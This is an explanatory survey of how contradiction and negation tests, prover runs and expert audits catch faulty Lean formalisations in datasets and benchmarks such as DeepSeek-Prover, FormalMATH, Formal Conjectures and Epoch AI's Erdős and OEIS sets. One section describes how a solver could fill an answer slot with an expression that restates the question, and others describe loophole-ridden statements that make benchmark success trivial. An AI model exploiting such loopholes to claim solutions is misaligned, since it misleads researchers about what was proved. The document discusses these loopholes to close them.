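3. Ask the prover to prove the negation of the whole statement. This is the negation test.
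4. Ask the prover to prove the statement itself.

A program can run the last two searches at the same time and stop when either succeeds. The contradiction test should come first, because a statement with contradictory hypotheses is often easy to prove, and a filter that stopped at that proof would record the statement as a sound theorem.

| The prover proves | The statement as written | What this suggests |
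|---|---|---|
| A contradiction from the hypotheses | True but vacuous | Usually an error, unless the theorem says that no such object exists |
| The negation | False | An error if the intended claim is true; possibly the answer if the question is open |
| Only the statement | True | The statement may be faithful, or easier than the intended problem |
| Nothing | Unknown | The statement may be hard to prove, hard to refute or undecidable |

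Failing to find a contradiction doesn't show that the hypotheses are consistent. The most direct way to show consistency is to give an example that satisfies all of them, as Nitpick did for Scott's axioms.

### How to negate a statement that has hypotheses

Suppose someone wants to write in Lean that every prime above 2 is odd, but forgets "above 2":

```
theorem foo (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) : Odd p := by
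  sorry
```

This is false because 2 is prime. Its negation is that not every prime is odd:

```
theorem foo_negation : ¬ ∀ p : ℕ, p.Prime → Odd p := by
  sorry
```

A prover can prove this with the single example p = 2. A tempting shortcut is to leave the hypotheses where they are and negate only the conclusion:

```
theorem foo_shortcut (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) : ¬ Odd p := by
  sorry
```

But this means that no prime is odd, and 3 is a counterexample. Since `foo` and `foo_shortcut` are both false, a filter that tries to prove only these two will find nothing, however strong its prover is.

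The shortcut can also make a true statement look false. If the hypotheses contradict each other, Lean will accept proofs of both the original statement and the shortcut version. If the conclusion is `False`, as in many theorems which say that something doesn't exist, the shortcut version concludes "not `False`", which is trivially true. The filter would therefore reject every theorem of this kind, including the correct ones.

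*FaithformBench* (2026), a benchmark for translating mathematical reasoning into Lean, forms the negation correctly, using a program that puts the negation sign in front of the whole statement, including "for all x". A prover then makes two attempts at the statement and its negation, and the program records the statement as proved, refuted or inconclusive. With this form, a statement can't be both proved and refuted unless Lean itself is inconsistent.

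### When a refutation shows an error

A proof of the negation shows that the statement is false as written. To conclude that someone made a mistake, one also has to believe that the intended claim is true.

This is usually safe to assume for a competition problem with a published solution, but the mistake may be in the source. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated statements from 50 research papers into Lean and reviewed the results. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then searched the files for errors and found translation mistakes for 11 papers. For another seven, the paper itself had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, and the theorem was false without it. The models found these gaps by reviewing the files. A proof of the negation would also have exposed them, but it would not have shown whether the translator or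 the mathematician was responsible.

If an AI system also supplied the answer to a problem, a refutation may only show that this answer was wrong.

A refutation may be the solution to an open question. AlphaProof Nexus answered problem 125 this way, and a filter that discarded every refuted statement would have lost this result. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures regularly run disproof attempts on open problems, but someone has to read each refutation to decide whether it answers the question or exposes an error in the formal statement.

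### DeepSeek-Prover: contradictory hypotheses in training data

The Chinese company DeepSeek used both tests to prepare training data for a prover (Xin, Guo and colleagues, 2024, *DeepSeek-Prover*). The researchers collected 869,659 problems from online exercises, exams and competitions, and used a language model to translate them into Lean. The model also graded the statements, and the researchers dropped those it rated "fair" or "poor".

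They then ran the contradiction test. One statement that failed it assumed that every complex number z satisfies z² = −1, z³ = −1 and z⁶ = 1. Setting z = 1 gives 1 = −1. The conclusion was about an angle, but Lean would have accepted a proof of any conclusion from this assumption.

Grading and the contradiction test left 712,073 statements. The researchers found that at least 20% of the model's statements were still incorrect after filtering, so they searched for proofs of each statement and its negation in parallel, and stopped when either search succeeded. This saved computing time, because a prover will otherwise use up all its attempts on a false statement. They also added the proofs of negations to the training data.

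In the paper, the two searches are Γ ⊢ P and Γ ⊢ ¬P. Γ usually stands for the hypotheses, so the second search appears to be the shortcut that negates only the conclusion. It would find false statements like z = 190 when z must be 17, but miss a statement that fails in only some of the cases it covers.

Two examples in the paper show further difficulties. One uses a matrix with rows (a, b, c), (1, 4, 9) and (3, 1, 2). The Lean statement assumes that the matrix's determinant equals D for all nonzero real numbers a, b and c, and concludes that D² = 154. The determinant is −a + 25b − 11c, which is 13 when a = b = c = 1 and 12 when a is changed to 2. No single D equals both, so the assumption is contradictory, as the filter correctly found.

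Xin and colleagues suggest a correction in which D is the determinant for one given choice of a, b and c. The new hypotheses are consistent, but the statement is now false, because D² is 169 when all three variables are 1. A statement corrected after one test should go through both again.

The other example is a vacuous statement that the paper presents as a successful translation. For the function f(x) = x³ − ax − 1, the statement is that if f(x) ≤ 0 only when x is below −1 or above 1, then a = 3. But f(0) is −1 for every a, and 0 is between −1 and 1, so the "if" part is never true and one could equally well prove that a = 4.

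The contradiction test could not have caught this. In the Lean code, the "if" part comes after the colon, as part of the conclusion, so replacing the conclusion with `False` also deletes the "if" part. The only remaining hypothesis is the formula for f, which does not lead to a contradiction. A filter can avoid this problem by first moving every such condition from the conclusion to the hypotheses.

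### AlphaProof: learning from proofs and refutations

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, the prover that refuted the draft of problem 918. According to Nature Asia, an AI system translated problems into 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof learned by trying to prove or disprove them.

A false translation does limited harm in this kind of training. If AlphaProof refutes it, the refutation is a valid proof and trains the model to find counterexamples. A vacuous translation is worse, because it rewards the model for a trivial proof.

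AlphaProof used the same approach on especially hard problems. According to the news article *DeepMind’s latest*, it created many variations of each problem, some simpler and some more general, and tried to prove or disprove them. Many variations are bound to be false, and a system that could only search for proofs would learn nothing from those.

### FormalMATH: how much the negation test removed

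*FormalMATH* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages of filtering, including a negation test used to save human work. Lean first rejected translations that did not compile. Several language models then translated each remaining statement back into English and compared it with the original, and a statement passed only if all of them approved it. Next, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 tried to prove the negation of each statement that was left. Finally, 12 people of International Mathematical Olympiad medallist ability read the statements.

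| After this stage | Share of translations left |
|---|---|
| Lean compiler | 92.4% |
| Language models | 31.7% |
| Negation test | 30.1% |
| Human experts | 21.7% |

(The paper gives the second figure as 32.7%, but only 31.7% fits the other numbers.)

The negation test removed 1.6% of all translations, or about one in 20 of those that reached it. One of the removed translations was a Lean statement that the numbers above 1 with a certain property are exactly 6, 9 and 15. The prover refuted it by checking 7, which also has the property.

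The experts then rejected 28% of the statements that had passed the negation test, about five times as many as the test had removed. The test probably missed these statements partly because the prover was weak by current standards. The better of two versions of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 could prove only about 10% of the finished problems. Many of the rejected statements were also probably true, so no prover could have refuted them.

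Both the prover and the experts missed at least one false statement, the exercise about the sets M and N, although the number 2 is a counterexample.

The exercise in which n = 0 leads to 0 = 1 also reached the finished set. The negation test couldn't have found that error, because a vacuous statement is true. Yu and colleagues did not include the contradiction test, which could have found it.

The language models removed far more statements than the negation test did, but such judges both reject valid statements and accept false ones. For *MathlibLemma* (2026), a benchmark of AI-generated lemmas, GPT-5.1 rejected between 30% and 37% of the proposed statements. Of the rejected statements the researchers examined, 54% were false and 46% were valid. The negation test finds few errors, but a correctly formed one never rejects a true statement, because Lean would not accept the refutation.

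### Worked example: four primes with a sum of 190

Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues (2026) report in *Ax-Prover* that their prover refuted the statement `number_theory_3098` during an evaluation. The statement comes from NuminaMath-LEAN, a collection of about 104,000 competition problems. An AI system translated about four fifths of them.

The statement concerns four numbers, p₁ to p₄. Its hypotheses are:

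- All four numbers are prime and less than 100.
- No two of them are equal.
- Each of them is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 or 9.

The conclusion is that they add up to 190. Only four numbers on the list are prime, so they must be 2, 3, 5 and 7, which add up to 17.

The source is evidently a competition problem that asks for four two-digit primes that together use each of the digits 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9 once. One solution is 23, 47, 59 and 61. No two-digit prime ends in 2, 4, 5 or 6, so these must be the tens digits, and the primes always sum to 170 + 20 = 190. The translation applied the list of digits to the primes themselves rather than to their digits.

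Ax-Prover first commented that the theorem had "contradictory premises" and that the sum had to be 17. Breen and colleagues repeat this description, but only the claim about the sum is right. The premises are consistent, since 2, 3, 5 and 7 satisfy all of them, so the contradiction test would not flag the theorem. If the premises had been contradictory, Ax-Prover could have proved the original theorem.

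The researchers then replaced the conclusion with the claim that "the sum is 190" is false, and Ax-Prover proved this version. They had used the shortcut, because the hypotheses stayed in place. The new theorem shows that no four numbers satisfying the hypotheses add up to 190. To refute the original, one also needs four numbers that do satisfy them. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 the refutation is complete:

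1. Put p₁ = 2, p₂ = 3, p₃ = 5 and p₄ = 7.
2. Check that these values satisfy all the hypotheses.
3. If the original theorem were true, it would follow that 17 = 190.

### Worked example: six consecutive integers

Qiu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MechMath*, tested their prover on 40 number theory problems from ProverBench. It solved 24 and identified four others as faulty. One of the four, `number_theory_p20`, asks for a contradiction from the assumption that natural numbers a and n satisfy:

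*a(a + 1)(a + 2)(a + 3)(a + 4)(a + 5) = n⁵*

The intended claim is that the product of six consecutive positive integers is never a fifth power. Qiu and colleagues describe it as saying that no positive integer is a product of six consecutive positive integers, which is false because 720 = 1·2·3·4·5·6. The formula shows that their description is missing the words "fifth power".

The claim is true for positive integers. Erdős and John Selfridge proved in 1975 that a product of two or more consecutive positive integers is never a square, a cube or any higher power. But the Lean version also allows a = 0 and n = 0. Both sides are then 0, so the assumption holds and the statement is false.

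The correct negation says that some a and n satisfy the equation, and a prover can prove it by giving one such pair. Adding the hypothesis a > 0 corrects the statement. No hypothesis on n is needed, because if a is positive, the product is positive and n cannot be 0.

The conclusion of this theorem is `False`, so passing the contradiction test means proving the theorem itself. A strong prover would derive `False` from the hypotheses of the corrected version too, and a filter that automatically discarded every problem with contradictory hypotheses would throw out a good one. A program can prevent this by skipping the test whenever the conclusion is `False`.

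The other three faulty problems also fail for simple reasons:

- `number_theory_p13` says that every odd divisor of 5x² + 1 leaves the remainder 1, 3, 7 or 9 on division by 20. The code allows negative divisors, and −1 leaves the remainder 19 in Lean. (The paper says that the remainder is negative, but the statement fails either way.)
- `number_theory_p28` takes a prime p that leaves the remainder 3 on division by 4, and multiplies the numbers k² + 1 for k from 0 to p − 2. It says that the product leaves the remainder 4 on division by p, but the remainder is 2. Including k = p − 1 would double it to 4 for every such p above 3, so the product probably stops one factor too early.
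- `number_theory_p6` gives a formula for rational solutions of x² − dy² = 1 and overlooks the case in which the denominator is 0.

In MechMath, language models rejected the problems while planning and reviewing proofs in ordinary language. MechMath did not prove the negations in Lean. For errors as simple as these, a person can check a counterexample by hand. In a large automatic filter, a Lean proof of the negation would make that check unnecessary.

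### Weakened statements

Neither test can detect a Lean statement that is weaker than the intended theorem. If the intended theorem is true and implies the Lean version, the Lean version is also true, so its negation has no proof. Its hypotheses are also usually consistent.

Trying to prove the negation misses many incorrect formal statements. The evaluation in *Beyond LLM Judge* includes 204 incorrect statements from ProofNet. Of these, 55 are labelled weaker than the original, 75 stronger and 64 neither. The other 10 had ambiguous or wrong source text. If the textbook theorems are true, the 55 weaker statements are true too, so the negation test can't detect them. It can detect the others only if they are false.

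Xin and colleagues print a weakened statement as an example of a faithful translation. Leaving out the details, it says that there is a number k such that, if f(k) has a certain value, then there is a number m for which the following holds:

*if F(m) has that value, then m = k*

For any k, setting m = k makes the last part true, because the translation used "if … then" where the problem needed "and". The statement passes both tests, and its proof uses no properties of f or F.

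Trying several answers can expose some weakened statements. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) describes a test for problems with exactly one correct answer. It puts different values into the same Lean statement and flags the statement if Lean accepts proofs for two of them. The miniF2F problem about the maximum of AMC + AM + MC + AC would fail this test, because a prover could prove an upper bound of 113 as easily as one of 112.

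This test flagged 1.8% of 626 problems that GPT-5.6 Sol had translated. It also catches vacuous statements, because contradictory hypotheses allow a proof of any answer. But it only applies to problems with a numerical or similar answer, and it depends on which wrong answers one tries. A prover could not show that the expression never exceeds 111.

Some builders remove statements that are too easy. *MathlibLemma* discarded 289 statements that `aesop`, a basic proof tool in Lean, could prove at once, leaving 4,028. The filter was meant to keep the benchmark difficult. It may also remove some weakened and vacuous statements, but a correct lemma can be just as easy to prove.

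### False statements that are hard to refute, and undecidable ones

A false statement can pass the negation test if it is too hard for the prover to refute. For instance, checking small values refutes the first Lean version of problem 56 but not the corrected version, which is also false.

Refuting a claim that something exists can be harder still. The negation of "some graph has these properties" is "no graph has these properties", which no single example can prove. Tools like Quickcheck help little here because they search for a value at which a statement fails. A prover has to find a general argument, as AlphaProof did for the draft of problem 918.

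Stronger provers will refute more of these statements, and researchers are also working on the search for counterexamples, as in *Learning to Disprove* (2026). An inconclusive result has little value if the search was brief. *FaithformBench*, for example, makes two attempts per statement, so a longer search might have refuted statements that those attempts did not.

No amount of searching will prove or refute an undecidable statement. For example, Lean's axioms neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, which says that no set is larger than the set of natural numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers.

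A translation error can make an easy claim undecidable. It is simple to prove in Lean that there is a one-to-one correspondence between the natural numbers and the integers. But someone might write this as `ℕ = ℤ`, which means that the two types are the same object. Lean's axioms don't settle whether they are, so the searches for a proof and for a disproof both fail, as they would on a faithful statement that is too hard for the prover.

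## The Formal Conjectures repository: provers run regularly as auditors

The maintainers of Formal Conjectures run provers on its statements repeatedly, and people inspect the results. The maintainers can't discard a statement just because a prover refutes it, since the refutation may answer an open problem.

### The audit cycle

*Formal Conjectures* describes a cycle with four steps:

1. A contributor submits a statement, nowadays usually written with AI tools. People who know Lean and the relevant area of mathematics review it, often with a language model that compares the code with the source. AlphaProof also runs on the submission before it enters the repository.
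2. AlphaProof and other provers regularly try to prove and disprove statements across the repository.
3. When a prover settles an open problem, someone checks whether the statement is faithful.
4. If it is, the maintainers mark the problem as solved and can link to the proof. If not, they revise the statement, and provers try the new version.

Short attempts cost little enough to run repeatedly. In the paper's evaluation, the cheaper AlphaProof setting used about three minutes on one Google TPU chip per attempt, or roughly 11 cents at the price Tsoukalas and colleagues give for the same type of chip. One attempt at each of the repository's 7,559 statements would cost about $800.

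The maintainers found that inspecting the provers' results "primarily reveals misformalizations". When a prover succeeded, the most common explanation was a mistake in the statement. The finding doesn't measure what share of the repository's mistakes the provers find, and they may still miss most of them.

The balance between mistakes and real solutions also changes as provers improve. The maintainers drew 100 open problems at random for a fixed benchmark. Their first runs, on modest budgets, solved none, but they have since marked 17 as solved. Thirteen have formal proofs, one follows from another new result, and three turned out to have been solved in the literature already.

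### The 291 corrections

Contributors have corrected 291 misformalizations so far:

| Type of error | Corrections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | 140 | 48% |
| Semantic | 103 | 35% |
| Implicit convention | 23 | 8% |
| Reporting | 15 | 5% |
| Syntactic | 9 | 3% |
| Mathematical | 1 | 0.3% |

Plain mistranslations, such as missing hypotheses, account for almost half. Another third come from Lean's conventions about numbers and other objects.

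*Formal Conjectures* does not report how many of these errors were found by provers and how many by reviewers, outside mathematicians or language models. The figures also cover only errors that somebody noticed, so any type of error that is especially hard to spot will be underrepresented.

According to the paper, prover runs can uncover errors of all six types. For example, AlphaProof's refutation of the draft of problem 918 exposed a reporting error. But a prover will reveal only the errors that make a statement easier to prove or refute.

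A formal statement sometimes needs more than one correction. Contributors changed the Lean version of Erdős problem 128 in at least four rounds. They restricted it to induced subgraphs and corrected a quantifier and an inequality about the number of vertices.

### The audit of 100 statements

The audit of 100 statements gives a better idea of what provers miss, because it did not depend on a prover succeeding. The maintainers drew the statements at random from everything except the open problems. The sample contained 50 solved research problems, 34 test lemmas, nine general facts about definitions, and seven textbook results. To find errors, the maintainers combined corrections already made in the repository with checks by people and language models.

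The 14 unfaithful statements differ in whether a prover could have exposed them:

| Effect of the error | Statements | Could a prover's result expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Different, but at least as hard | 7 | No |
| Unprovable as written | 4 | Yes, if the prover can refute it |
| Weaker, with a trivial shortcut | At most 2 | Yes, through an easy proof |
| Weaker, without a trivial shortcut | At least 1 | Probably not |

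At best, then, easy proofs and refutations could have exposed six of the 14 errors (43%), assuming that all four unprovable statements are false and that a prover can refute them.

The paper reports only that the four statements have no proof, so no prover can score above 96%. A statement without a proof may be false, or it may be undecidable, like the claim that the types `ℕ` and `ℤ` are equal. The four are probably false, because most translation mistakes make a statement fail in some extreme case.

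Even so, AlphaProof didn't refute any of them. The maintainers ran it on the whole set ten times at each of two search budgets, one 16 times the other. Judged by these runs, a prover's results could have exposed at most the two statements with shortcuts, or 14% of the errors. Even those two could easily have been missed, since test lemmas are expected to have short proofs.

The disproofs may be missing because AlphaProof had probably tried many of these statements before, and contributors would have corrected the ones it refuted. The remaining errors would then be ones that AlphaProof tends to miss. These figures may therefore understate the share of the original errors that provers caught.

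The sample is small, so the overall error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 22%. The rate may be higher for research problems. Forty-three of the 100 statements are test lemmas and general facts about definitions, and the repository has proofs of about 98% of such statements. If all 14 errors were among the other 57 statements, about a quarter of those would be unfaithful. Open problems resemble the solved research problems more than they resemble the test lemmas, so 14% is probably a low estimate for them.

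### Test lemmas and solved cases

The repository encourages contributors to prove several simple facts about each new definition. These test lemmas can catch errors before a prover exploits them. The repository contains 2,144 test lemmas and 608 more general facts, which together make up 36% of its statements. All but 35 of the test lemmas have a proof.

Solved cases of an open problem can serve the same purpose. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Mathematicians conjecture that there is one of size 4k for every positive whole number k. They have proved this for every k below 167, the first open case. A contributor can state the solved cases next to the conjecture, using the same definitions. If a prover disproves a solved case, the result can't be a mathematical discovery, so the definitions must be wrong.

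These checks mainly test definitions, so they are unlikely to catch an error like the one in the first version of problem 56, where every definition was correct but a hypothesis was missing.

### The 492 OEIS conjectures

Test lemmas matter most when an AI system writes the statements. Tsoukalas and colleagues collected 2,649 open conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public database of number sequences. They asked Gemini to choose 500 that were interesting but not famous, and a Gemini-based system translated them into Lean. They dropped eight because of a change of Lean version, which left 492.

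Before AlphaProof Nexus could attempt a conjecture, it had to prove that the Lean definition produced the first few terms of the sequence.

Sequence A022030 is a good illustration, although it may not be one of the 492. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, define its first two terms as 4 and 16. Each later term starts from the square of the previous term divided by the term before that. Odd-numbered terms (the third, fifth and so on) are this quotient rounded up, minus 1. Even-numbered terms are the quotient rounded down, plus 1. The sequence begins 4, 16, 63, 249, 984.

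The conjecture is that, from the fifth term on, each term is 4 times the previous one, minus the term three places back, plus the term four places back. For example, 984 = 4·249 − 16 + 4.

Suppose the Lean code always rounds down, an easy mistake because Lean's division of natural numbers does so. The third term is still 63, because 256/4 is a whole number, and the fourth is still 249, but the fifth becomes 983. Test lemmas that stop at the fourth term would pass despite the error. The conjecture would fail at the fifth term, so a prover could refute it immediately in the negation test, revealing the error that the test lemmas missed.

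AlphaProof Nexus proved 44 of the 492 conjectures. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) reports that a person reviewed all 44 and found no misformalizations. Tsoukalas and colleagues write that the system found proofs for 44 conjectures that a manual review judged correctly formalized and previously unproven, which could also mean that 44 were left after the review rejected others. The result is therefore weak evidence that errors are rare in the whole set.

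Adamczewski, a researcher at Epoch AI, turned the 492 statements into a benchmark without checking them further. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of them with a spending limit of $50 per statement, more than three times as many as AlphaProof Nexus. Most of these results therefore concern statements that the earlier review of 44 did not cover.

Adamczewski expects some of the statements to be wrong and the wrong ones to be easier to resolve. If so, errors will be more common among the resolved statements than in the whole set. For example, if 25 of the 492 statements were wrong and the model resolved 20 of those, errors would make up 5% of the benchmark but 14% of the model's successes.

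The low cost of a proof doesn't help to find incorrect formal statements, because cheap proofs of correct statements are normal in this set. The conjectures that Claude Opus 4.8 resolved cost about $10 each on average, and most of the conjectures had probably received little attention. For almost half of them, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no outside references.

Adamczewski argues that the benchmark is still useful for comparing models, because errors are unlikely to favour one model strongly over another. That is a reasonable defence of the ranking, but it doesn't justify treating all 147 results as solved conjectures.

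Adamczewski verified the 147 solutions again with Comparator, which compares a theorem with a trusted copy. Comparator rejected the solutions to five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect. It also accepted two proofs that the first checker had rejected only because it ran out of computing resources, so the corrected score was 144.

### Answers that only restate the question

Many open problems ask for a number or a set. Their Lean versions contain an answer slot, which the solver has to fill in before proving that the answer is right. Formal Conjectures would write "What is the smallest n with property P?" like this:

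```
def smallest_n.answer : ℕ := sorry

theorem smallest_n :
    IsLeast {n : ℕ | P n} smallest_n.answer := by
  sorry
```

The first `sorry` stands for the answer and the second for the proof. The theorem is that the answer is the smallest n with property P.

A useful answer would be a number such as 42. But a solver could also enter `sInf {n : ℕ | P n}`, Lean's expression for the smallest n with property P. The theorem then becomes the claim that this n is the smallest with property P. The solver only has to prove that such an n exists, and Lean will accept the proof even though nobody has learned which number it is.

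The separate slot keeps the solver from choosing what a question means. In Lean, 1 / 2 * 2 is 0 for natural numbers and 1 for rational numbers. If a question reads `1 / 2 * 2 = sorry`, the solver can choose the meaning by entering a natural 0 or a rational 1. Declaring in advance that the answer is a rational number fixes the meaning. But such a declaration does not prevent a solver from restating the question. As *Formal Conjectures* acknowledges, Lean cannot check whether an answer is mathematically meaningful, so a person or an AI system has to do so.

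The repository used to formalize a yes-or-no question about a statement P as "the answer is equivalent to P", and the solver was supposed to enter "true" or "false" as the answer. Entering P itself left only "P is equivalent to P" to prove, which is trivial. The repository now states P directly, and a prover has to prove either P or its negation. The maintainers made the change to simplify checking by outside tools and to avoid mistakes with quantifiers, but it also removes this shortcut.

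Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, compare the slot with two other ways of writing such questions, neither of which suits open problems:

- The Lean statement can include the answer, but then someone has to know it. When a language model translated 300 competition problems without seeing their solutions, it inserted an answer of its own in about 71% of cases. A wrong guess makes the statement false. The researchers' translation system reduced the figure to 2.7%.
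- The statement can say only that a suitable object exists. This may be much easier than finding it. In the example above, a smallest n exists as soon as any n has property P.

Some questions have so few possible answers that one can write a separate statement for each. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks how many colours one needs to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7. Adamczewski and Bloom replaced the answer slot with three conjectures, one for each number, so a solver can no longer answer "the number of colours that the plane needs". However, disproving one of the three counts as a success, even though it leaves two possible answers.

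### The h1 audit of October 2026

At the end of October 2026, Moalla and colleagues, from Meta and several universities, reported an audit of 236 statements that Formal Conjectures listed as open. They used a different prover, h1, which gives a general-purpose language model tools for writing and checking Lean code. The model keeps working on a problem until an independent checker accepts the result or the budget runs out.

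With GPT-5.6 Sol as its model, h1 solved eight, including variants of two Erdős problems, three OEIS conjectures (among them the one about A022030), and a question about quantum states of nine particles. It also disproved several statements in a few steps, and these turned out to have been formalized incorrectly. Most of the errors have since been corrected in the repository.

The best-known problem among them was the smooth Poincaré conjecture in dimension four, which says that every smooth manifold that is homotopy equivalent to the four-dimensional sphere is the same smooth space as the sphere. A manifold is a space that looks like ordinary flat space near every point. Two spaces are homotopy equivalent if, roughly, one can stretch and squash one into the other.

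Mathematicians normally require a manifold to be Hausdorff, meaning that any two different points have non-overlapping neighbourhoods. In Lean this is a separate hypothesis, `T2Space`, and the definition behind the formal conjecture left it out.

Without that hypothesis, one can build a counterexample by adding a flap to the sphere:

1. Take a small ball inside the sphere and a second copy of the same ball. Glue one open half of the copy to the matching half of the original. The other half of the copy is the flap.
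2. Every point still has a neighbourhood that looks like flat space, so the result meets the weaker definition of a manifold.
3. One can push the flap back into the glued half, so the new space is homotopy equivalent to the sphere.
4. Where the flap begins, each of its points has a twin on the sphere, and every neighbourhood of one overlaps every neighbourhood of the other. No two points of the sphere behave like this, so the spaces are different.

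This construction also works in dimension three, where Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture more than 20 years ago. If a contributor had stated that solved case with the same definition, they could have discovered the error from its refutation, without having to judge a claim about an open problem.

A short refutation of a famous conjecture can also be genuine. The Jacobian conjecture says that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge published a counterexample in three dimensions, found with Claude Fable 5. According to *Formal Conjectures*, a formal proof confirmed it against the statement already in the repository. That statement predates the counterexample, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit. The counterexample is also the kind of map the conjecture was about, unlike the sphere with a flap,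 which is not what topologists mean by a manifold.

Moalla and colleagues list ten faulty statements by name, including the Poincaré variant, as well as others with answer slots that a solver could exploit. Apart from the Poincaré variant, they do not say which of these errors h1 exposed by a disproof. The errors affect the statements in different ways:

- Erdős problem 507 concerns the smallest triangle formed by three points of a set. The Lean version used a signed area, which can be negative, and let a triangle use the same point twice, which gives it area 0.
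- Green's problem 16 asks for a quantity that depends on N, but the Lean version had one slot for a single number that had to work for every N. No number can.
- Erdős problems 566 and 567 are about Ramsey numbers, which count the points of a network. The Lean versions used size Ramsey numbers, which count its connections. This is a different question and not an obviously easier one.
- Conjecture 100 of "Written on the Wall II", a list of conjectures about graphs, involves the complement of a graph, which joins exactly those points that the graph leaves unjoined. The Lean version used the graph itself.

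After the researchers corrected conjecture 100 and another from the same list, h1 proved both. So two of its eight solutions are to conjectures whose statements were wrong when the researchers took them from the repository.

Ten errors in 236 statements is a rate of about 4%, well below the 14% in the maintainers' own audit. The samples contain different kinds of statements, but one would expect a lower rate if h1 mostly detected errors that affected its proofs.

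The instructions given to h1 may also have kept the number down. The model was to attempt a disproof only if it had concrete evidence that the statement was false, and difficulty in finding a proof was not enough. This avoids wasted effort on true statements, but it also means that h1, unlike the filter in *FaithformBench*, did not look for refutations systematically.

### Epoch AI's Erdős benchmark: an expert reads first

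Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark of open Erdős problems has 68 conjectures, 50 of which came from Formal Conjectures. An AI system translated the other 18, and an expert, Bloom, compared each translation with the original problem before any prover attempted it.

Few people are better placed to do this than Bloom, who also maintains the website's wording of the problems. A careful reader can notice that a statement is harder than the problem or about something slightly different. Half of the errors in the audit of 100 statements were of these two kinds, and no prover could have revealed them. But this kind of review takes an expert's time, and Formal Conjectures has more than 100 times as many statements as the benchmark.

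Bloom's role was smaller for the other 50 statements. Where the repository offered several versions of a problem, he chose the one that represented it best. The paper does not describe a separate check of the Lean code, so the accuracy of these statements depends mainly on the repository's own reviews and prover runs. If 14% were unfaithful, that would be seven statements. The real number may be lower, because these are some of the best-known Erdős problems and more people have probably read them.

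The benchmark's results also indirectly test the statements. Five models attempted all 68 conjectures, with a budget of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. Several models would probably have solved a statement with a trivial loophole for a few dollars, so the set probably contains few such loopholes. The failures don't rule out formal statements that are harder than the original problems.

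By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's page for the benchmark. Bloom has written plain-language explanations of the five that GPT-6 Astra solved in Epoch AI's own attempts. To write them, he had to work out what each Lean proof does, which gave him a second chance to notice if it answered a different question from the one Erdős asked.

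## The Navier–Stokes and Connes rigidity proofs: disputes that ease of proof did not raise

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the 166-page written proof was correct but found it very hard to read. Five weeks before that announcement, OpenAI had announced a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, a problem from the early 1980s, accompanied by about 37,000 lines of Lean.

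Neither proof was suspiciously short. In both cases, people still questioned whether the Lean code matched the mathematics.

### The theorem that OpenAI proved

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians want to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. Charles Fefferman wrote the Clay Institute's official description of the problem in 2000. It lists four alternatives, and a proof of any one of them is a solution:

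- **(A) and (B).** With no outside force, every smooth starting flow stays smooth forever. In (A) the fluid fills all of space, and in (B) the flow repeats periodically.
- **(C) and (D).** For some smooth starting flow and some smooth outside force, no smooth solution lasts forever. (C) is about all of space and (D) is about the periodic case.

OpenAI proved (C) and (D) for every positive viscosity. The Lean proofs are in a public repository, OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*.

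The Lean statement came from Formal Conjectures. According to *Formal Conjectures*, OpenAI changed only its imports, attributes, namespace and notation, which should not affect its meaning. Anyone who doubts this can check by proving in Lean that the two versions are equivalent, which should be very easy if these are the only differences. OpenAI also provides instructions for checking the proofs with Comparator.

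### Where the written proof and the Lean proof differ

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, October 2026) points out two places where the Lean proof does not follow the written one.

The first is Lemma 8.6, which is about a smooth function F that repeats in two directions and has average zero. The lemma inverts N, the derivative in the fixed direction (√2 − 1, 1), and bounds the first m derivatives of the result, N⁻¹F. The written bound uses the first m + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest Lean bound is weaker because it uses m + 5.

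A short calculation shows where these numbers come from:

1. Write F as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂) other than (0, 0). Let |k| be the length of k.
2. Undoing N divides each wave by a fixed multiple of (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂. This number can be small, but it is always at least some constant divided by 1 + |k|. The division therefore enlarges a wave by at most a constant times 1 + |k|.
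3. Taking m derivatives enlarges it by at most m more factors of this kind.
4. If the first s derivatives of F are bounded, the wave for k had a size of at most a constant divided by (1 + |k|)ˢ.
5. The total is at most a constant times the sum of 1/(1 + |k|)ˢ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ over all k. In two dimensions this sum is finite if the exponent is larger than 2. It is 3 when s = m + 4, and 4 when s = m + 5.

Both bounds are therefore true. The Lean proof reuses a general lemma that requires one more derivative than the written argument does. F is smooth, so that derivative exists.

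The second difference is in a proof that two solutions of the same equations must be identical. The written proof bounds a term involving the pressure using only the size of the difference between the two solutions' velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how quickly that difference varies from place to place. Bastounis and colleagues find the two bounds hard to compare. The Lean bound is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment and the written one at almost every moment.

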